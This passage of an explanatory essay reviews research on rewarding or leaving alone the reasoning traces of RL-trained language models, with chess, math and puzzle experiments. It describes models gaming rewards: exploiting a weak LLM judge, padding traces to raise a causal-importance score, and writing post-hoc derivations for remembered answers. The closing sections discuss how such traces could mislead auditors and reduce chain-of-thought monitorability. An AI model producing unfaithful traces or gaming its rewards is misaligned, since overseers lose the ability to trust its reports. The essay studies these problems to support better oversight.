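The simplest explanation is that the reported checkpoint comes from before step 200. The researchers may have chosen the most accurate checkpoint, as they did in two other comparisons. If missing estimates caused the entire increase in error, the share of moves without a win rate would have grown from about 21% to about 86% by the time the error reached 0.90. In that case, choosing by accuracy would have avoided the worst of the collapse, but only by luck, and would have hidden the collapse from anyone who read only the main results.

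It is also possible that the error peaked and then fell, or that the appendix describes a different run. In a separate experiment, models with the same kind of training had an average accuracy of 0.518 over three random seeds, compared with 0.534 for Qwen3-8B in the main results. The main results could therefore come from an unusually good run or checkpoint, but Kim and colleagues don't say which model the average covers. Models that also received reasoning rewards had a slightly higher average in that experiment than Qwen3-8B did in the main results, so there is no consistent sign that the main results show only the best runs.

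This uncertainty affects the claim that smaller models collapse more completely. The errors of almost 1.0 for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B could have come from any checkpoint after about step 100. If the Qwen3-8B figure comes from an earlier stage of training, the table exaggerates the effect of model size.

### Thirty equally accurate checkpoints

The checkpoint with the highest score may have come first by chance. Suppose that a run has reached a plateau and 30 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 0.50. A developer tests each on a fresh set of 1,000 questions, so the scores have independent errors, with a standard error of about 0.016. On average, the highest score will be about two standard errors above the true accuracy, or 0.533. The developer will see an apparent gain of more than three points, although every checkpoint was equally likely to score highest.

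Now suppose judged quality falls steadily along the plateau, from 3.0 at the first checkpoint to 2.4 at the last. On average, the chosen checkpoint will have a quality of 2.7, the same as one drawn at random. The developer could not tell from the accuracy scores that quality had fallen, or that the first checkpoint was just as accurate and had better traces.

In practice, developers test all the checkpoints on the same questions, so the errors are correlated. If any two checkpoints disagree on about 10% of the questions, the best score will average about 0.515 instead of 0.533. The apparent gain is smaller, but the choice of checkpoint is just as arbitrary.

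If accuracy is still rising slowly, the choice is no longer arbitrary. Suppose a late checkpoint is truly one percentage point more accurate than an early one, and the standard error of the paired comparison is also one point. This rule will pick the late checkpoint about 84% of the time, however bad its reasoning traces are, because it puts even a tiny gain in accuracy ahead of any loss in their quality.

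Real training runs also suggest that the highest validation score is a weak guide. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) chose a checkpoint from each of 60 runs on mathematics problems by its accuracy on a little over 300 validation examples. On separate test questions, this gained 0.01 percentage points over using the last checkpoint, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. In 12 further runs on commonsense questions, with 1,024 validation examples, the gain was 0.09 points and the interval again included zero.

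In a slightly larger collection of 75 runs, the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points. Much of that gap was evidently luck, or too hard to detect with a few hundred questions. But using the full validation set instead of 32 examples did improve the choice by 0.32 points in mathematics.

Chang and colleagues studied SFT and measured only accuracy, so their results don't test the chess findings. Reinforcement learning can also go wrong more suddenly than SFT, which makes being able to return to an earlier checkpoint more valuable. Their method for measuring luck would work equally well for reinforcement learning. They split the test questions in half, choose a checkpoint using one half, and score it on both. The inflation is how much better the checkpoint does on the half used to choose it. A developer can do this with existing scores.

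Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) picked the best checkpoint of each run on 30% of its test problems and reported accuracy on the other 70%. One configuration scored 0.844, 0.094 and 0.531 with three random seeds. A developer who trained only once would have missed even differences this large, and choosing another checkpoint probably would not have fixed the run that scored 0.094. Trace quality may vary between runs in the same way, so comparing checkpoints from a single run gives only weak evidence about the training method.

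### Rules that take the trace into account

One alternative is to shortlist the checkpoints within one standard error of the highest accuracy, then choose the one with the best reasoning. In both chess pairs, this method would choose the earlier checkpoint. In the invented example with independent errors, the shortlist would contain about five of the 30 checkpoints on average. If the judge measured quality perfectly, the chosen checkpoint would have a quality of about 2.9, compared with 2.7 when choosing by accuracy alone.

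The shortlist also saves money. With three judges and four scales, as in the chess study, rating 1,000 traces from each of 30 checkpoints would take 360,000 ratings. Rating only the five on the shortlist would take 60,000. The cost is much lower where a program can check the claims in a trace, as it can with chess moves and arithmetic.

But this rule allows larger losses of accuracy when the test is less precise. On the 30 questions of an AIME, with one attempt at each, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so a much less accurate checkpoint could qualify. A developer can avoid this by using paired comparisons and setting a maximum acceptable loss in advance, such as one percentage point. Luck also affects the choice by judged quality, because the highest of several noisy scores is probably too high. For Qwen3-8B, the rule would favour the earlier checkpoint because of a difference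 of 0.028 that came entirely from fluency. Rating a fresh set of traces from the chosen checkpoint would at least give an unbiased estimate of its quality.

A developer could instead set a minimum quality score and keep the most accurate checkpoint that reaches it. This needs little judging, because the developer can start with the most accurate checkpoint and work down until one passes. It works best against a severe collapse. A minimum internal consistency of 0.9 would have rejected all four chess models in the main results after outcome-only training, including the two whose consistency had fallen to almost zero. The same models met that minimum before outcome-only training, but their accuracy was at most 0.215. So the developer might have to give up a lot of accuracy or train the model differently.

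The minimum is hard to justify, particularly for ratings by language models. If it were 2.5 out of 5, both Qwen checkpoints would pass and both Llama checkpoints would fail on the average rating from the three chess judges. The earlier Llama checkpoint would also pass on GPT-4o's ratings alone, while all four would fail on Claude's. The rule would still choose by accuracy among the checkpoints that pass, so it would not address a gradual decline in ratings that stayed above the minimum.

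Tu and colleagues suggest that developers consider stopping training early when calibration gets worse, even if the reward is still rising. Calibration is easy to monitor because it requires only the model's probability for its own answer and whether that answer was right. However, a well-calibrated model can still write an empty or misleading trace, so calibration is at best an indirect guide to reasoning quality.

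The least restrictive option is to keep choosing by accuracy but report both measures. Tu and colleagues recommend publishing answer-based and process-based scores together, along with calibration and the variation between repeated runs. A user who needs only answers and an auditor who needs sound traces can then reach different decisions. But reporting both scores doesn't determine which checkpoint the developer should release, and the process-based score is only as reliable as the judge or program that produces it.

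A developer should report accuracy and reasoning scores from the same checkpoint, along with its training step, so that readers don't combine one checkpoint's accuracy with another's reasoning. Scores from every saved checkpoint would be better. For the Llama chess model, these would show whether the drop from 2.406 to 2.267 was part of a steady decline or just fluctuation between checkpoints.

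## Whether rewarding the reasoning repairs it, and at what cost

If an unrewarded reasoning trace can decay, the obvious remedy is to reward it. Researchers have tried this in several ways, and most of these methods improved the property they rewarded without reducing accuracy. It is harder to tell whether the models reason better or have only learned to write what the reward measures.

### An early comparison

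Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), more than two years before R1. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K's grade-school math problems. With five worked examples in its prompt, the outcome-trained model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, then learned to imitate those that ended in the correct answer. The process-trained model learned by SFT from the dataset's human-written solutions. In the test, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer. People then checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model.

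| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty traces among correct answers | Range across raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| SFT on human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| SFT, then outcome-only | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |

Answer accuracy was similar in the first two rows, but the outcome-trained model wrote many more faulty traces. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and correctly answered 12.

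The ranges are wide because the raters often disagreed. The low end includes only traces in which both raters found a mistake, while the high end includes those in which either did. The last row is the best test of whether outcome rewards damage sound reasoning, because that model had learned from human solutions first. Its traces got only slightly worse, and the change was not statistically significant. So the outcome-trained model's traces may be faulty more because it never learned from sound solutions than because the reward did harm.

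Uesato and colleagues also found that a reward can improve the steps without anyone labelling them. They trained a second model to predict, after each step, whether the solution would reach the right answer. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77%. Checking the steps was apparently easier for it than working out the answer. Without SFT, a model trained on this predictor's scores had faulty traces for 5.5% of its correct answers, compared with 12.4% for one trained directly on the answers. (In both cases the predictor also chose among the 96 solutions.) Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not work outside mathematics, because wrong steps lead to right answers more often in other fields.

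### Claims that a program can check

Kim and colleagues avoided both human labels and learned predictors in their chess study. The template their models learned through SFT puts every claim in a fixed place, so a program can find each one by matching patterns and compare it with the engine's analysis. They call the method verifiable process supervision. Its total reward is:

Total reward = format reward + move reward + λ × reasoning reward

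The move reward is the same as in outcome-only training, and λ, which sets the importance of the reasoning, is 1. The reasoning reward is a weighted average of seven scores between 0 and 1. Six cover claims about the position: the win rate, the advantage in pawns, the likely continuation, and any capture, check or forced mate. The seventh measures internal consistency.

A numerical claim can earn partial credit. A win rate within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's scores 1, and the score falls linearly to 0 at an error of 10 points. If the engine gives 75% and the model writes 80%, the score is 1 − (5 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1), or about 0.51. A missing claim scores 0, so the model can no longer omit its win rates without losing credit.

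The weights shift during training towards whatever the model does worst. For each of the seven parts, the program keeps a running average μ of the model's recent scores. The weight is then proportional to:

e^((1 − μ)/T)

The constant T controls how much the weights differ. Suppose T is 1 and the model averages 1.0 on checks, 0.05 on continuations and 0.5 on the other five parts. The weights are then 0.08 for checks, 0.22 for continuations and 0.14 for each of the others. A minimum weight keeps some of the training on skills the model has already learned.

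In the run that Kim and colleagues describe, the model mastered checks within 50 steps, and continuations ended with the largest weight, 0.24. Shifting the weights made little difference compared with fixed weights when models had trained on 10,000 positions in SFT. After SFT on a million positions, it lowered the win-rate error from 22.0 to 18.7 percentage points. Extra weight on a hard skill probably helps only if the model has already learned enough to improve at it.

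The results for Qwen3-8B show what the claim checks added.

| Measure | After SFT | Outcome-only | With claim checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.212 | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| Internal consistency | 0.961 | 0.721 | 0.978 |
| Win-rate error | 0.310 | 0.452 | 0.218 |
| Captures identified correctly | 0.399 | 0.215 | 0.615 |
| Continuations matching the engine's | 0.323 | 0.183 | 0.376 |

Accuracy was effectively the same with and without the checks, and every measure of the trace was better than it had been after SFT. The other three models had similar results. Even Qwen3-1.7B, which had dropped most of its analysis under outcome-only training, reached a consistency of 0.979.

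The improved traces still contain many false claims. Qwen3-8B misidentified 38% of captures, and its estimated win rates were off by an average of 22 percentage points. Its high consistency means it follows its own estimates, including the bad ones. The reward and the test also use nearly the same measures, so some improvement was expected.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the trained models cope with different prompts. When the prompt allowed free-form reasoning, accuracy fell from 0.542 to 0.494 in the models trained with claim checks and from 0.518 to 0.477 in those trained without them. Kim and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell less with the checks, but it fell slightly more, and the difference is too small to favour either method.

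An experiment on grade-school math helps explain why the method works. Kim and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-0.6B for correct arithmetic, for giving an answer that matched the conclusion of its reasoning trace, or for both.

| Reward in addition to the answer | Accuracy | Correct arithmetic steps | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Arithmetic | 0.753 | 0.906 | 0.817 |
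| Consistency | 0.752 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| Both | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

Rewarding consistency alone raised the share of correct arithmetic steps by about 20 percentage points, even though the program gave no credit for arithmetic in that run. A likely reason is that once the answer has to match the trace, a wrong calculation usually produces a wrong answer, so the ordinary outcome reward discourages wrong calculations too. The result fits the idea that steps deteriorate when the answer stops depending on them.

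The checks lengthened each training step for Qwen3-8B only slightly, from about 610 seconds to 630, not counting the engine analysis that Kim and colleagues ran beforehand. A greater limitation is that the method needs claims with a predictable form and a known truth value. Chess and arithmetic provide both, but a legal argument or a medical diagnosis contains many steps that no program can verify.

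### A few worked traces first

Yu and colleagues left the reward unchanged and gave the model better traces to start from. They chose eight puzzles on which outcome-only training had left causal importance and sufficiency near zero, including small sudokus and rotating a grid of numbers. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote example traces as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the traces but not the final answers, and then trained it with ordinary GRPO.

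| Example traces | Causal importance after GRPO | Sufficiency after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without examples and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 in the runs with more examples. Two or eight examples were enough to stop the traces from collapsing. Increasing the number of examples from 64 to 512 improved sufficiency but had almost no effect on causal importance.

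In the chess study, by contrast, SFT on 10,000 traces did not stop outcome-only training from weakening the link between trace and answer. The content of the examples may explain the difference. A worked sudoku demonstrates a procedure that leads to the answer, so a model that follows it earns more reward. The chess examples taught the models to write win rates, which they could not estimate well, and ignoring a bad estimate can lead to a better move.

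A person could write 64 traces in a few days, but this approach depends on someone already knowing a good way to solve the task. The traces also give the model new information. The gain in accuracy may come from o3-mini's methods, and the gain in causal importance may follow because the model now has a method worth using. Both gains are real, but they do not show that examples would help on a task where nobody can supply a better method.

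### Rewarding causal importance or sufficiency

Yu and colleagues also added their own two measures to the reward, in separate runs that needed no example traces:

Reward = outcome reward + α × sufficiency

Reward = outcome reward + β × causal importance

Of the several values of α and β tested, 1 gave the best trade-off. Training on either measure generally also improved the other, and final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. In three further runs with a reward for causal importance, accuracy rose more slowly at first but ended at about the same level.

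Sufficiency also improved under the stricter version of the test, which removes paraphrases of the question, so copying the question into the trace does not explain the whole gain.

The sample traces are mixed. On a puzzle that asks for a grid rotated by 810 degrees, the outcome-trained model described a method without writing the grid. With either added reward, the model wrote out the numbers and rotated them correctly. On another puzzle, which asks how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate, both added rewards produced more detail than the vague plan from outcome-only training, but the reasoning was nonsense. The model rewarded for causal importance filled two lists with apparently arbitrary numbers and answered 557. The model rewarded for sufficiency counted ten swaps for each of two patterns, then concluded that the minimum was −1 because the two counts were equal.

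That is possible because neither measure tests whether a step is true. With α = 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer with an insufficient one. The model can earn both rewards by being correct and clear, but on a puzzle it can't solve, the added reward still favors writing something definite. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy did not reliably improve on tasks where the starting model scored near zero.

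Another weakness of causal importance as a reward is that a model can raise its score by delaying the decisive step. In the egg example with four cutting points, adding four more points of filler before the calculation would keep the model's confidence low at six of the eight points and raise the score from 0.27 to 0.40. The reasoning would be the same, but the reader would have to read more text to reach it. Yu and colleagues do not report that this happened. Their check of trace quality found more concrete steps and calculations after training with these rewards, but less varied language than after SFT.

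The sufficiency reward is expensive because another model has to read every trace twice. For a single puzzle, one pass over 20,000 training questions with four responses each takes 160,000 readings. Yu and colleagues had already halved the number of responses per question to save money, and they could not afford to repeat the sufficiency runs with different random seeds. They reduced the cost of the causal importance reward by cutting each trace at only ten points.

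### Marking schemes for each problem

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward that scores each trace against a rubric to catch flawed positives. It focuses especially on "miracle steps", where a trace goes wrong or gets stuck and then suddenly states the correct result without deriving it.

They suspected that the model was often recalling an answer from its pretraining data, so they made it answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed positive. This correlation is consistent with the idea that the model can recall answers it can't derive, though easier answers could also explain part of the difference.

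Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each of about 9,000 problems and scored sample solutions against the rubrics. A small model then learned to predict those scores. During reinforcement learning, the small model's score for the whole trace replaced the usual check of the final answer. Mang and colleagues compared the resulting 4B model with one trained only on correct answers. The table shows how many flawed positives of each of four kinds the two models produced.

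| Flaw | Outcome-only | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported jump to the answer | 175 | 50 |
| Operation used without checking that it is valid | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Unsupported jumps fell by 71%, but harmless errors, like the slip over dozens in the egg problem, became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer derivations, which leave more room for small mistakes. The added errors are a drawback for a student learning from the trace.

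These counts exclude traces that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, on the grounds that a rubric could not have helped with them. Among traces that the small scoring model gave full marks, 17.6% still contained flawed reasoning.

Mang and colleagues also had people label about 860 correct answers from the two models. The labellers judged the reasoning flawed in 38% of the outcome-trained model's correct answers and 33% of the rubric-trained model's, a gap that could be due to chance. The rubric may therefore have changed the type of flaw more than how often a correct answer has one. The rubric-trained model did have more sound solutions in the labelled sample (304 against 251), which fits its higher accuracy.

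On the 2024 AIME, the share of questions with at least one sound and correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini judged those solutions and had also written the rubrics and the scores used to train the reward model, so its judgments could have favoured the rubric-trained model. Human labels suggest they did not, since Gemini missed eight of 152 flawed traces from the outcome-trained model and only one of 153 from the rubric-trained model.

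The method depends on a stronger model, Gemini, to write the rubrics, and Mang and colleagues dropped any problem on which Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference. They also could not separate the effect of the rubrics from that of Gemini's ability, because having Gemini score every step directly would have taken about 200 calls per problem, compared with one to write a rubric. The scoring model stays fixed during training, so its scores may become less reliable as the trained model improves, and it might mark down a valid approach it has never seen.

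### A judge that rewards style

Kim and colleagues tested a simpler approach, in which a language model rates each trace and the ratings become part of the reward. GPT-4o-mini scored the chess traces on the four scales from their evaluation. Two other judges then rated traces from the trained Qwen3-8B. The table compares their overall ratings for this model, the outcome-only model without SFT, and the model trained with claim checks.

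| Reward | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Move only | 2.713 | 2.710 |
| Move and a judge's ratings | 2.248 | 2.649 |
| Move and claim checks | 3.417 | 3.501 |

The model trained on a judge's ratings did worse than the one trained on program checks, on every scale and with both judges. It also scored below the model whose traces earned no reward, although the difference was small with Gemini as the judge. Kim and colleagues describe its traces as informal "thinking-out-loud" and suggest that GPT-4o-mini scored self-questioning as careful thought, but they did not test this explanation. Training also took about 25% longer because the judge had to rate every response.

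The clarity scale's bias towards the template exaggerates the claim-checked model's lead, but that model also led on relevance, by 0.53 points with GPT-4o and 0.19 with Gemini. The comparison with the outcome-only model is more surprising, because a developer would expect training on these four scales to raise the scores at least a little. Evidently, a weak judge gives high scores to some outputs that stronger judges would not, and reinforcement learning can steer a model towards those outputs.

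Rewarding the reasoning might work better with a more accurate judge. The rubric reward also relies on a learned model, but that model checks each solution against criteria for what a valid solution to that specific problem must establish. When tested on detecting flawed positives, it reached an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a model of similar size that received only a general list of faults. Specific criteria leave less room for style to affect the score, but a judge with an F1 score of 0.69 still makes many errors that training can exploit.

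### The case for leaving the trace alone

Some researchers would rather not reward the trace at all, even with a perfect judge. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that training pressure on a trace can make it less informative about the model's actual reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had already noted that a written trace may not represent what happens inside the network, where most of the computation takes place. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the trace during training.

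A model can respond to a reward on its trace by changing how it reaches its answers or by changing only what it writes, and a reward based on the text can't distinguish the two. If the model jumps to 19 in the egg problem because it remembers the answer, the jump is a flaw, but it is also a visible clue that the model did not work the answer out. A rubric that penalizes unsupported jumps could teach the model to do the calculation, or it could teach the model to remember 19 as before and fill the gap with a plausible derivation. In the second case, the trace would score higher but give an auditor less evidence of how the model got its answer.

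Mang and colleagues' experiment does not show which of these happened when unsupported jumps fell from 175 to 50. The gain on new AIME questions suggests that the model did learn to solve more problems properly. Repeating their direct-answer test on the rubric-trained model would give better evidence. If the model could still recall correct answers as easily as before on the problems where jumps had disappeared, it might not be using some of the new derivations to reach its answers.

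An unrewarded trace is not necessarily informative either. An auditor learns nothing from the futoshiki model's "reasoning process here". OpenAI also reported a decline in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. If its practice of keeping graders away from the trace covered that model, the practice was not enough to prevent the decline. But an auditor can easily see when a trace is empty. The case for leaving traces unrewarded is strongest for a developer who is more worried about being misled by a convincing trace than about having no useful trace.

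SFT on example traces also shapes what the model writes. Yu and colleagues' examples were explanations for a student, and a model that imitates them learns to sound like a teacher whether or not it follows the steps. In their experiment, causal importance rose along with sufficiency, so the model did use what it wrote, but a developer should check this rather than assume it.

### Facts and appearances

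The argument against rewarding traces applies most clearly to rewards for reasoning that looks good, because a model can earn higher marks for fluency or apparent care just by changing its wording. When factual claims are rewarded, the score depends on the board or the arithmetic rather than a reader's impression, so a change of tone can't make a false claim count as true.

But a trace can misrepresent how the model found its answer even if every claim in it is true. Suppose the model remembers that the answer to the egg problem is 19 and then writes "6 × 4 = 24" and "24 − 5 = 19". Every claim would pass the check, and the answer would match the conclusion. A student could safely learn from this trace, but an auditor would be wrong to treat it as a record of how the model got 19.

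Kim and colleagues' editing experiment gives some evidence that, in chess, training with claim checks makes a model's answer depend more on its trace. When they changed the order of the win rates in the trace, the model trained with claim checks changed its move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the outcome-trained model. When they replaced the move named in the conclusion, the figures were 83.6% and 57.8%. These results are more convincing than the gains on the rewarded measures because the reward did not include this test.

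The experiment shows that the model uses its win rates when answering, but not how it produces them. The model could choose a move early and then give that move the highest win rate. The consistency reward allows this because it compares parts of the trace with each other, not with the board. The reward for accurate win rates should discourage it, but that reward is zero for any error above 10 percentage points, and the average error was about 22. Many estimates therefore probably received no reward, and the model could have adjusted them to fit its chosen move without losing reward.

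Yu and colleagues' method could test for this. Researchers would cut the trace just before the first win-rate estimate, force the model to answer, and count how often it chose the same move as it did with the full trace. If it usually did, the estimates would be justifications written after the choice, even though later edits to them could still change the answer.

Rewarding factual claims seems to carry less risk than rewarding reasoning that looks good. The risk is lowest where a program can check the claim exactly and the answer follows from it, as in arithmetic. It is higher for loose estimates and for rewards that only require parts of the trace to agree. No published experiment seems to have directly compared how these rewards affect how much a trace reveals. An experiment could train the same model with no trace reward, with claim checks and with a judge, then give each version questions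 with hints, as Chen and colleagues did, and count how often the model discloses in its trace that it used them.

A developer may also be able to avoid the conflict by keeping two versions of the reasoning. In Kim and Lee's method, for example, a second model rewrites the trace to make it easier to check. Rewards for clarity could apply only to the rewrite, leaving the original trace for auditors. Readers would still need some assurance that the two versions describe the same reasoning.
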